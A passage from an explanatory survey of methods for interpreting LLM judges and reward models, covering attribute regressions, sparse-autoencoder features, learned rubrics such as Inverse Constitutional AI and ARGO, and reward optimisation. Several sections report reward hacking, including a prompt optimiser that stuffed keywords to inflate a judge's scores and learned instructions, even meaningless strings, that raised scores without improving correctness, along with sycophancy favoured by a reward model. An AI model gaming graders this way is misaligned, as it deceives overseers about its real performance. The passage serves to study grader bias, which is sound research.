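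Reweighting sometimes made good judges worse. On JudgeBench, where many comparisons depend on correctness, Kimi-K3's agreement with the labels fell from 93.5% to 80.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 88.3% to 79.2%. A plausible explanation is that these judges can work out the right answer when they see the whole problem, and summing 87 separate comparisons loses some of that ability.

The right weights also depend on whose labels a developer wants to match. Choosing the longer answer agrees with 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, but with 27% in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark dataset. A length correction that improves agreement with one dataset would therefore reduce agreement with the other.

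Cao and colleagues also compared new weights with a rubric of six heavily weighted attributes, which they had given to four of the judges. They refitted the weights for the same six attributes to make the comparison fair. The table shows agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | No change | Rubric naming six attributes | New weights on the same six | New weights on all 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
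| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 69.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 71.58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 74.29% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 72.04% |

The rubric and the new weights both helped every judge, and the new weights helped more for three of the four. The rubric lists the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one counts and what to do when they conflict, whereas the regression learns this from the labels. The strongest judge did just as well with the rubric, which may mean that larger models need less help with the trade-offs, but four judges are too few to tell.

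Fine-tuning the judge on the labels is the more common remedy. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning for all four judges. With all 35,156 training labels, fine-tuning beat reweighting for three of them, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. One reason could be that a fine-tuned judge can learn to treat an attribute differently on different questions, which fixed weights can't do.

### Attributes discovered from the answers

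All 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* came from a list, so the method could miss a bias that nobody thought to include. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find attributes in the answers themselves. This method, designed for human preference data, has three steps.

The first step is to find recurring differences between paired answers. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each difference using a few active features. Movva and colleagues used 32 features in all, with about four active for any pair. This step doesn't use the verdicts. It identifies which preferences a dataset could reveal, since a preference for emojis can't show up in the verdicts if the paired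 answers never differ in emoji use.

The second step names the features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then reads other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the description if those marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The third step fits a logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in length as a control:

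P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

A positive β means that people tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, among pairs with the same difference in length.

Movva and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well the features predict human choices. Given one pair in which people chose A and another in which they chose B, the AUC is the chance that the regression gives A a higher probability in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across the datasets, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. So 32 features, most of them inactive for any given pair, recovered about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

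The feature names also partly match the reasons people give. In one dataset, annotators' written explanations for their choices matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

### What three LLM judges preferred

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied this method to three prompted LLM judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They combined three datasets of human preferences into 27,734 pairs of answers and asked each judge to pick the better one in each pair. Because the same LLM judge can label every dataset, they could train one autoencoder on all three together. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer because correctness would dominate those verdicts and their method would be unlikely to detect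 it.

The judges agreed with the human choices about 70% of the time and with one another about 82%. To find where the judges differed from people, Wedgwood and colleagues computed a length-controlled win-rate difference for each feature. This estimates how much an answer's chance of winning changes when it has the feature and its rival has the opposite. If an answer would win 45% of the time without the feature and 55% with it, the difference is 10 percentage points.

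Some of the clearest gaps between the judges and people involved refusals. On a feature that Wedgwood and colleagues describe as fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing, the win-rate difference was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. On a milder feature for answering potentially sensitive requests, Claude was about four points below people, while the other two judges were close to people. Claude was also the only judge to mark down answers that took a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

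Whether these gaps count as bias depends on whose preferences the judge is compared with. One of the three datasets comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In many of those cases, the refusal was appropriate and the winning answer was unsafe. In HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset of human preferences, annotators favoured refusing violent or illegal requests. A judge that favours refusals more than LMArena's voters do may be closer to what its developers intended.

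Other gaps between the judges and people were less predictable. All three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned slightly or strongly the other way. Both the judges and people preferred answers framed around emotions, empathy or spirituality to answers about personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was at least seven points stronger.

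The change of direction on concreteness is the more convincing of these two results. Human choices in pooled data are noisy, and random noise pulls every win-rate difference towards zero. People could therefore appear to have a weaker preference for empathy because their votes are less consistent, but random noise would not turn a preference for concreteness into a preference against it.

The method can also help explain known biases. Some of GPT-5.1's apparent self-preference, for example, may be a preference for refusals. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did, and in about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the feature for harmful requests was active.

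Wedgwood and colleagues also tried two specialised Reddit collections, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. On academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal replies, while Reddit users tended to favour short and informal ones. On legal questions, it was about 16 points more favourable than Reddit users to replies that clarify facts or formal procedures over replies that suggest lawsuits or surveillance technology, and about 16 points more favourable to detailed advice over replies that just tell the user to contact the police.

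These Reddit results should be checked before anyone relies on them. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed with the labels in a related Reddit dataset between 47% and 62% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Reddit users may have nearly opposite tastes on these two forums, but reversed human labels would produce the same low figure, and they would also reverse every human preference in the comparison. The finding on informal academic replies has some support from Movva and colleagues, who found that Reddit users preferred informal language in a broader sample.

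### Features with names and features that predict

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder with four other ways of producing 32 features. In the table, a feature counts as nameable if a language model's description of it passed the statistical test on new pairs. PCA (principal component analysis), an older technique, finds the directions in which data vary most. Lasso is a form of regression that keeps only the most useful inputs. The supervised methods start from a neural network that the researchers trained to predict the judge's verdicts.

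| Method | Nameable features out of 32 | AUC for GPT-5.1 | AUC for Claude | AUC for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on answer differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on answer differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, then lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA on the trained network | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the trained network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

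None of these methods produces features that people can understand and that also predict the judge's verdicts well. The method with the most nameable features predicts the verdicts weakly, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.66. The supervised methods reach 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their features have a description that passes the test.

The trade-off arises because the methods have different objectives. The unsupervised autoencoder doesn't use verdicts. It learns differences that come up often, such as whether a response refuses or answers, and these tend to be easy to describe whether or not they affect the judge's verdict. The trained network keeps whatever helps to predict the verdict, so one of its features might be a mix of tone, specificity and relevance to the question that no short phrase would describe.

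Wedgwood and colleagues conclude from the gap that verdicts depend on the answers in a strongly nonlinear way, which a weighted sum of differences can't capture. That seems likely, but the trained network also has the advantage of receiving the question. This is less of a concern because Movva and colleagues found that adding the question did not improve predictions of human choices. The network's higher scores could also be somewhat inflated. Wedgwood and colleagues describe one random split of the data for training the network and another for testing the regression, but don't state that the splits are the same. If they differ, the network was trained on the judge's verdicts for some of the test pairs.

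Position bias probably lowers every score in the table. Claude chose the second answer 61% of the time, even though the answers were in random order. Features of the answers can't predict choices the judge made because of position.

For someone auditing a judge, the weak predictions are the more serious limitation. The 18 named features are real patterns in Claude's or GPT-5.1's choices, but most of what decides a verdict lies outside them, so finding nothing worrying among the 18 is little reassurance about the judge. The test for the names is also lenient, because a description passes if it does significantly better than chance on pairs where the feature is strong, even if it misses part of what the feature responds to.

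### From association to cause

A weight from any of these regressions records an association, which may not be causal. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices, and one of their results shows how misleading an association can be. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared answers written to express different values, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate. The annotators were apparently rejecting irrelevant material, because when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

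The same regression on an LLM judge's verdicts could produce the same weight for the same reason. A developer who read that weight as political bias would try to correct a bias that isn't there. A surrogate with that weight would also mark down a good answer to a question about recycling, where sustainability is what the user asked about.

Statistical controls only partly solve this problem. Wedgwood and colleagues control for length when they calculate win-rate differences, but the formula in their appendix doesn't control for the other features. The judges' apparent preference for concrete and measurable processes might therefore be a preference for specific advice or a confident tone, if these features usually appear together. *JudgeProfile* includes all 87 attributes in one regression, which helps with the attributes on the list but not with omitted ones.

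*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that calculates its score as a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features. These weights determine the score rather than only being associated with it, so anyone can see exactly how much each feature contributed. However, a language model names the features by reading examples, and a wrong name would mislead a developer even when the weight is exact. Prompted LLM judges have no such formula, so a researcher has to edit the answers to find out whether concreteness itself causes GPT-5.1 to choose one.

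## Learning a written rubric that reproduces a grader's preferences

A surrogate can also be a written rubric. Instead of fitting weights, a researcher can search for text that makes a language model return the same verdicts as the grader under study. Text can express conditions that a weighted sum can't, such as "prefer the shorter answer unless the user asked for detail", and anyone can read it. But a rubric produces no verdicts until a judge applies it, so the surrogate is the rubric and that judge together, and it is hard to work out how much each contributes.

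### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers for training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, starting with finished judgments and searching for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. They worked mainly with human choices, but *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) suggests using the same approach to look for biases in a model's own verdicts.

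The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads two answers and the label showing which one won, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as a preference for politeness.
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The researchers keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for the first answer or the second, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
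5. The researchers drop principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to reproduce the labels. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keep the top few.

The testing matters because a language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any single choice. When Findeis and colleagues left out the last two steps, agreement fell on every dataset they tried.

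The most convincing experiment in "Inverse Constitutional AI" took human preferences from AlpacaEval and swapped the winner and loser in every pair. When asked simply for the better answer, GPT-4o matched 27% of the swapped labels. With a constitution learned from 65 swapped pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on new pairs. The principles must have caused the improvement, because GPT-4o usually preferred the opposite answers without them. On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, so that test is much less informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same constitutions for the swapped labels, did no better than chance.

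Findeis and colleagues also looked for principles that nobody would want a grader to follow. Preferring the answer with a numbered list matched 73% of human choices in the 12% of AlpacaEval pairs where it was relevant. Preferring the overly long answer matched 57% in Chatbot Arena, where it was relevant to almost every pair. Findeis and colleagues warn that these associations can't show whether the raters used the principles.

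### Compressing many criteria into a few

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Auto-Rubric, which tests criteria as it writes them. For each pair of answers, a language model writes criteria that would explain the preference, and a judge applies them to that same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. This produces a large pool of criteria, many of which repeat one another or suit only one question.

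To shrink the pool, Xie and colleagues turn each criterion into an embedding. They then keep adding whichever criterion most increases the coding rate, a measure of how much distinct content a set holds:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²·|R|))

E contains the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose every embedding has length 1. A single criterion then has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07. The search can therefore stop when new criteria mostly repeat old ones.

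In the experiments, the procedure stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. A final step grouped these under five headings, with specific checks under each. The coding rate does not depend on the verdicts, so it can favour an unusual criterion that rarely decides one.

The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks for graders. The rubrics in the last column came from human preferences.

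| Judge | No rubric | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84% | 84.45% | 84.60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47% | 83.54% | 86.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.33% | 87.75% | 88.85% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that human preferences are highly compressible. On RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% with their rubric, which was learned from 70 preference pairs, while a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. But Qwen3-8B already scored 74.37% without a rubric, so the 70 pairs added about 6.5 points to what it had learned from far more examples in its own training.

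*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the method to image generation and editing, accepts this reading. Its rubrics improved judges' accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points, which it attributes to helping the judges apply knowledge they already had. This is fine for building a better judge but less useful for studying a particular grader, because a rubric that works by making the judge more careful reveals little about the grader whose labels it reproduces.

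### ARGO

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method developed at OpenAI for explaining a reward model. ARGO uses three models. The reward model is the grader under study. The policy is a language model that learns to write rubrics. The judge is a reasoning model that applies each rubric to pairs of answers and stays fixed during training.

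Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes a set of candidate rubrics, typically with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers. A rubric scores well if the judge's preferences come close to the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the policy's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

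"Close" here refers to probabilities. The reward model gives each pair a probability that answer A beats answer B, and so does the judge with its rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

minimise over rubrics: average of KL(reward model's probability, judge's probability given the rubric)

If the reward model's probability for A is p and the judge's is q, the divergence for that pair is:

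KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 0.80 and the judge gives it 0.60. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092. If a better rubric moves the judge to 0.75, the divergence falls to about 0.007. The table adds other cases.

| Judge's probability for A | Same winner as the reward model? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
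| 0.80 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.007 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.092 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.258 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.429 |

The divergence separates 0.60, 0.75 and 0.99, which a count of matching verdicts would treat as equally good. It penalises the overconfident judge more than the one that narrowly picks the wrong answer. This gives ARGO some information about how strongly the reward model prefers an answer, which can distinguish between criteria that always pick the same winners.

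Other projects use reinforcement learning to write rubrics, but mostly to build accurate graders. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give a reward of 1 when the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and they alternate between training the judge and training the rubric writer. Training the judge makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it would be a mistake in a study of an existing grader, because the judge could learn the grader's preferences without those preferences appearing in the rubric.

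*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and rewards a rubric if the preferred answer gets the higher score. It notes that telling two given answers apart is a different goal from being faithful to the task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) adds a reward for rubrics that another language model rates as good. That reward could also mislead a study of a grader, because if a reward model favours emojis, an accurate rubric has to include them, even if they seem a poor standard.

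### What the learned rubrics contained

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, each trained on a different population's choices between chat answers. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consists of experts who know more about OpenAI's policies. The table summarises the published excerpts.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Addressing the request directly | Delivering exactly what the user asked for, with few extras |
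| Accuracy | Fourth on the list | Second on the list |
| Uncertain requests | Penalises refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | Prefers a targeted question to a half-answer |
| Characteristic likes | Code, lists, a confident and affirming tone | Natural wording, refusals under 60 words |
| Characteristic dislikes | Abstract explanations with no examples | Menus of options, false claims such as "email sent" |

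Population A's rubric describes concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Its list of apparent biases also includes "taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it". Sodhi and colleagues worry that training on this reward model would produce a chatbot that confidently supplies whatever the user requested, with errors that are noticeable only on closer reading. They call this pattern mild sycophancy.

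Differences between the raters may explain only part of the contrast between the populations. Sodhi and colleagues note that the two datasets also contain different questions and answers. If Population B's questions led chatbots to invent details more often, even identical raters could have produced a rubric that emphasized invention more. Having both reward models score the same pairs would remove this problem.

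A separate experiment examined a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgments of visual appeal. The two pages in each pair had the same content but different designs. The learned rubric gave most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though some of its buttons were broken. This preference reflects its training, since the raters were judging looks.

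The rubrics changed considerably over about 1,000 training steps. Population B's early rubrics had elaborate rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 for any answer with an invented citation. From step 200, percentage weights were common, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, most of the caps and weights disappeared, which left the judge to combine the criteria without a formula. Accuracy rose during training. Sodhi and colleagues think the early rules were brittle and easy to misapply.

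That is probably right, but the late rubrics list what matters without saying how much each item counts. If the judge's own weighting matched the reward model better than any written formula did, training would have favoured rubrics that leave the weighting to the judge. The surrogate would then be more accurate, but its rubric would explain less of the reward model's preferences.

### The verdicts a rubric misses

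For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model's labels work better because they smooth out noise in human choices.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the post doesn't specify whether the 64% is agreement with the reward model or with the users. If it is with the reward model, only one of the two sets of rubrics was trained on the labels used in the test. If it is with the users, noise alone could account for the gap. Suppose the reward model agrees with users on 77% of pairs, and its disagreements with them are unrelated to the rubric's errors. A rubric that matches the reward model on 76% of pairs would then match the users on 64% (0.76 × 0.77 + 0.24 × 0.23).

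The 76% agreement leaves about one verdict in four unexplained. Guessing would score 50%, so the rubric and judge recover roughly half of what guessing would miss. How worrying the remaining disagreement is depends on which pairs it involves. Suppose the reward model gives the two responses nearly equal scores on 40% of pairs, and the judge matches half of those verdicts by chance. Those pairs would account for 20 of the 24 points of disagreement, and the judge would agree with the reward model on 93% of the others, which would be a good result. If the reward model's scores are rarely that close, many of its clear preferences depend on something that the rubric lacks or that the judge can't apply.

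Sodhi and colleagues report only one overall figure, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. Breaking that figure down by the reward model's confidence would help, as would reading the pairs where the model was most confident but the judge disagreed. Some of the missing criteria may be hard to put into words, or may apply only to certain kinds of question. They could still matter a lot in reinforcement learning, which can amplify a feature that rarely decides a verdict on ordinary answers. Some researchers therefore train a policy on the grader's scores and look at what it learns.

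### Different rubrics that fit equally well

Findeis and colleagues warned that several constitutions might explain the same data equally well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They ran Inverse Constitutional AI twice on PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, once with DeepSeek v3.1 and once with GPT-4o mini. The resulting surrogates matched 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, but their principles differed. DeepSeek's emphasised relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to elaborate, giving cash-flow advice and avoiding mention of past recipe failures.

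Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of runs because their scores were close, so the pair doesn't show how often runs score this closely. But anyone who saw only the DeepSeek list might have concluded that PRISM's raters cared most about empathy.

Auto-Rubric's ablation also supports this. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the selected criteria raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 75.55% to 82.27%. Criteria drawn at random from the pool raised it to 79.11%, more than half the gain, so a randomly chosen rubric would also have looked successful.

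Individual criteria may be dispensable too. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, deleted one to three randomly chosen criteria from the rubrics in a training set, most of which had at least seven, and retrained a rubric-based reward model. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. Retraining may have let the model compensate, so this is weaker evidence than the same result would be without retraining. Still, a criterion's presence in an accurate rubric is weak evidence that the verdicts depend on it.

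ARGO has the same problem. Sodhi and colleagues tracked the 50 best rubrics from each stage of training but published excerpts from only one of the top rubrics for each population. The finding is fairly solid if most of the others also tolerate minor inaccuracies, but it could be an accident of wording if only a few do. Counting the rubrics that do would take little effort, as would checking whether a second training run produces the same biases.

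### What the judge adds

A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by applying the same principles in two ways. They had a language model read the whole list and choose an answer, and separately they counted each principle as one vote and took the majority choice. Averaged over three datasets and six models, the two methods picked the same answer 73.4% of the time. The language model matched human choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote.

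Clifford and colleagues attribute part of the language model's accuracy to its own preferences. In the AlpacaEval results in their appendix, at least half of DeepSeek's 30 principles were relevant to none of the 128 test pairs. A majority vote of the principles matched 61.7% of the labels, while DeepSeek, reading the same list, matched 68.0%. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have reached that accuracy by applying principles that were mostly irrelevant.

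Better principles reduce the problem. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak candidate principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%, and the majority vote nearly caught up with the other method in accuracy, at 64.6% against 65.5%.

Different models can also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered one of the original principles relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so most, but not all, of the disagreement between models is ordinary inconsistency. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gave the same criteria to seven judges and found that the choice of judge affected which criteria carried the preference information much more than how much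 the whole set recovered. A rubric might therefore remain about as accurate with a different judge, even if different criteria account for that accuracy.

ARGO keeps its judge fixed, so any improvement during training must come from the rubrics. But Sodhi and colleagues report no score for the judge without a rubric, so we can't tell how much of its 76% agreement with the reward model comes from the rubric. The rubric would account for six points if the judge alone agreed on 70% of pairs, and 21 points if it agreed on 55%.

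Population B's excerpts also contain at least one conflict. The main criteria include matching the user's language, but under the list of biases, an answer in the wrong language is acceptable if it is fluent and natural. Someone reading the rubric can't predict which of the two the judge will follow. Running the rubric with a second judge, or with a fixed rule for combining criteria, would show how many verdicts depend on such choices.

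### Bias statements without an intervention

The statement that Population A's reward model prefers responses that accept the user's premises is a hypothesis written by the policy. ARGO rewards each rubric as a whole, so an inaccurate sentence can survive if the rest of the rubric is good. Inverse Constitutional AI, by contrast, tests each principle separately. The policy is a language model and may well have picked up from its training data the idea that chatbots flatter their users, so it could include that idea in a rubric without any evidence from this reward model.

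Even if the association is real, a preference for correctness could explain it. Most premises in users' questions are probably true, so a reward model that rewarded only correctness would usually favour answers that accept the premise, and a rubric that rewarded acceptance would agree with it most of the time. The two explanations predict different scores when the premise is false. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make a related point about sycophancy in *From Constitutions to Control*. They don't think a grader can judge it reliably from one answer, because agreement with a user may be sincere, so their grader compares the answer with new answers to the same question with the user's opinion removed.

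Sodhi and colleagues describe no test of this kind for any of the listed biases. The web page with broken buttons is from an existing pair that fits the rubric, but the two pages differ in many ways. A direct test would be easy because the reward model can score any text. For the premise bias, a researcher could write one answer that accepts a question's false premise and a close copy that corrects it, then compare the scores across many such questions. For Population B, the researcher could pad a 50-word refusal to 70 words and see whether its score drops. Some later methods use such rewrites to train the model that writes the explanation.

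### Whether editing the rubric would help

Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that ARGO's single rubric for a whole domain may be too coarse when the domain covers both sales reports and legal documents. They suggest combining shared criteria with criteria specific to each question.

Researchers don't know whether deleting an unwanted preference from a learned rubric, then training a policy with the remaining rubric, produces a policy without that preference. The deletion might not change the policy's behaviour, or it might introduce new faults.

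Gaebler and colleagues tested something close to this. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and fitted weights for 89 of them from a language model's rankings of answers. They found that the fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, so they changed it to penalise sycophancy. Models fine-tuned on the answers that scored highest under the new reward were much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training. Some edits had side effects. For example, raising the weight on fulfilling requests made models more helpful but also more willing to help with harmful requests.

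The result is encouraging for rubric editing in general, but those criteria came from a published document, and each had an explicit weight that the researchers could change. ARGO's final rubrics mostly have no weights. Even if the sentence about accepted premises were deleted, a judge that rewards them without being told to could continue to do so.

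## Training a model to raise the score and reading what it learned

To find preferences that a learned rubric misses, a researcher can train a model to raise the grader's scores and compare its answers before and after training. Any consistent change may reflect a criterion the grader applies. ARGO also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards rubrics for reproducing the grader's preferences, whereas this method uses the grader's score as the reward.

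Developers sometimes run this experiment by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that found an LLM judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every rationale opened with a fixed passage full of those words. The scores went up, although the passage added no content.

### Learning instructions for a frozen model

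Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment on purpose, with three language models. A small model, the generator, reads a question and writes instructions for answering it. A second model receives the question and the instructions and writes the answer. The third is an LLM judge, Command R+, which rates the answer from 1 to 10 using Zheng and colleagues' prompt for single answers. Only the generator learns, and its objective is:

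maximise over π: E over q, p, c of R(q, c), where p ~ π(p | q) and c ~ M(c | p, q)

Here q is a question, p the instructions, c the answer, π the generator, M the frozen answering model and R the judge's score. Training adjusts the generator so that its instructions lead to the highest average score. R doesn't depend on p because the judge never sees the instructions, so the instructions can raise the score only by changing the answer.

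In training, the generator writes two sets of instructions for the same question, and the judge scores the two resulting answers, R and R′. The loss is:

loss = (R − R′ − β(g − g′))²

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more likely the generator is to write the first set of instructions now than before training, and g′ is the same for the second set. If the scores are 8 and 7 and β = 1, the loss is zero once training has multiplied the odds of the first set over the second by e, or about 2.7. Alazraki and colleagues used β = 0.03, which makes that factor e^(1/0.03), or about 300 trillion. Such a small β allows the instructions to drift far from ordinary text if that raises the score.

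### Higher scores without more correct answers

Alazraki and colleagues trained the generators on questions from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and tested them on MT-Bench. The table shows average scores from Command R+ without and with the learned instructions.

| Question type | Command R7B | Command R | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.43 → 6.51 | 5.94 → 7.11 | 7.48 → 7.23 |
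| Reasoning | 5.25 → 5.89 | 6.14 → 6.85 | 5.19 → 6.64 |
| Coding | 6.33 → 7.49 | 7.06 → 7.47 | 7.94 → 7.73 |
| Humanities | 8.84 → 8.88 | 8.92 → 8.90 | 8.90 → 8.92 |
| All eight types | 7.29 → 7.93 | 7.83 → 8.18 | 8.06 → 8.22 |

Maths questions make up an eighth of the benchmark but account for about 60% of Command R7B's gain. Answers on writing, roleplay, extraction, science and the humanities already averaged around 8.5 or higher, so their scores had little room to rise. The large share from maths therefore doesn't mean that the judge's hidden preferences apply mainly to maths.

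The instructions did not make the answers more accurate. Across the three answering models, 45.9% of final answers to maths and reasoning questions were correct without the instructions and 44.2% with them. The judge had reference answers to these questions, so it could have checked the final answers against them.

The accuracy figures pool three models and two types of question, so they can't rule out a real improvement in Command R7B's maths, where the score rose most. Human ratings make that unlikely. Experts rated Command R7B's answers on all eight question types without knowing which came from the learned instructions. The average was 6.22 without the instructions and 6.24 with them. If the experts' maths ratings had risen as much as the judge's, and their other ratings hadn't changed, their average would have risen by nearly 0.4.

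Three judges that played no part in training also scored the new answers higher. Command R7B's average rose from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. The generator therefore learned to exploit something that judges other than Command R+ also reward. The evidence from a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, is weaker. Command R7B's score rose from 58.3 to 61.8 out of 100 with Command R+ as the judge, but its rise from 27.6 to 28.8 with GPT-4 as the judge was within the noise.

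### The case for layout

Alazraki and colleagues read the maths and reasoning answers and noticed that the new ones were more clearly structured, usually with separate paragraphs under explanatory headings. Since accuracy hadn't improved, they suggest that layout alone may explain the higher scores. The six factors listed in the judge's prompt don't include layout. The pairwise version of the prompt, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), contains warnings about the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names, but not about formatting.

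Extra length is an unlikely explanation. When Alazraki and colleagues had Command R7B lengthen its original answers, its average score barely moved, from 7.29 to 7.31, and GPT-4o-mini's scores fell from 6.40 to 5.61.

But the learned instructions may have changed other things besides the layout. An answer with a heading for each step probably also shows more of its steps. The judge's prompt includes depth and detail among the factors to consider, so a wrong answer with visible working might deserve some extra credit. The new answers could also sound more confident. The experiment never varies layout alone, so the effect of layout on the score remains a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by adding headings to an answer without changing its wording and checking whether the score moves.

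### Instructions that nobody can read

This design is attractive partly because the generator writes its instructions in words. If the instructions worked because they described what the judge likes to the answering model, a researcher could learn the judge's preferences by reading them.

Some of the learned instructions are readable. The Command generators usually wrote a plan for the answer, like a teacher's advice before an exam. However, their prompt had asked for that kind of advice, so a sensible plan is weak evidence about what the judge rewards. The table also compares the learned instructions with no instructions, so part of the gain could come from having any advice at all.

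Other instructions were useless as explanations. The Llama generator tended to repeat phrases, and without a question to read, it produced meaningless strings of letters. Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 8.19 with those strings, compared with 8.22 with instructions written for each question and 8.06 with no instructions. These gains are small but larger than the typical variation between runs, and random strings of the same length didn't raise scores.

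Fluent instructions can be just as uninformative. When Alazraki and colleagues gave the Command generator no prompt, it wrote clear English about unrelated subjects, such as software version numbers, yet Command R7B's average score still rose from 7.29 to 7.70.

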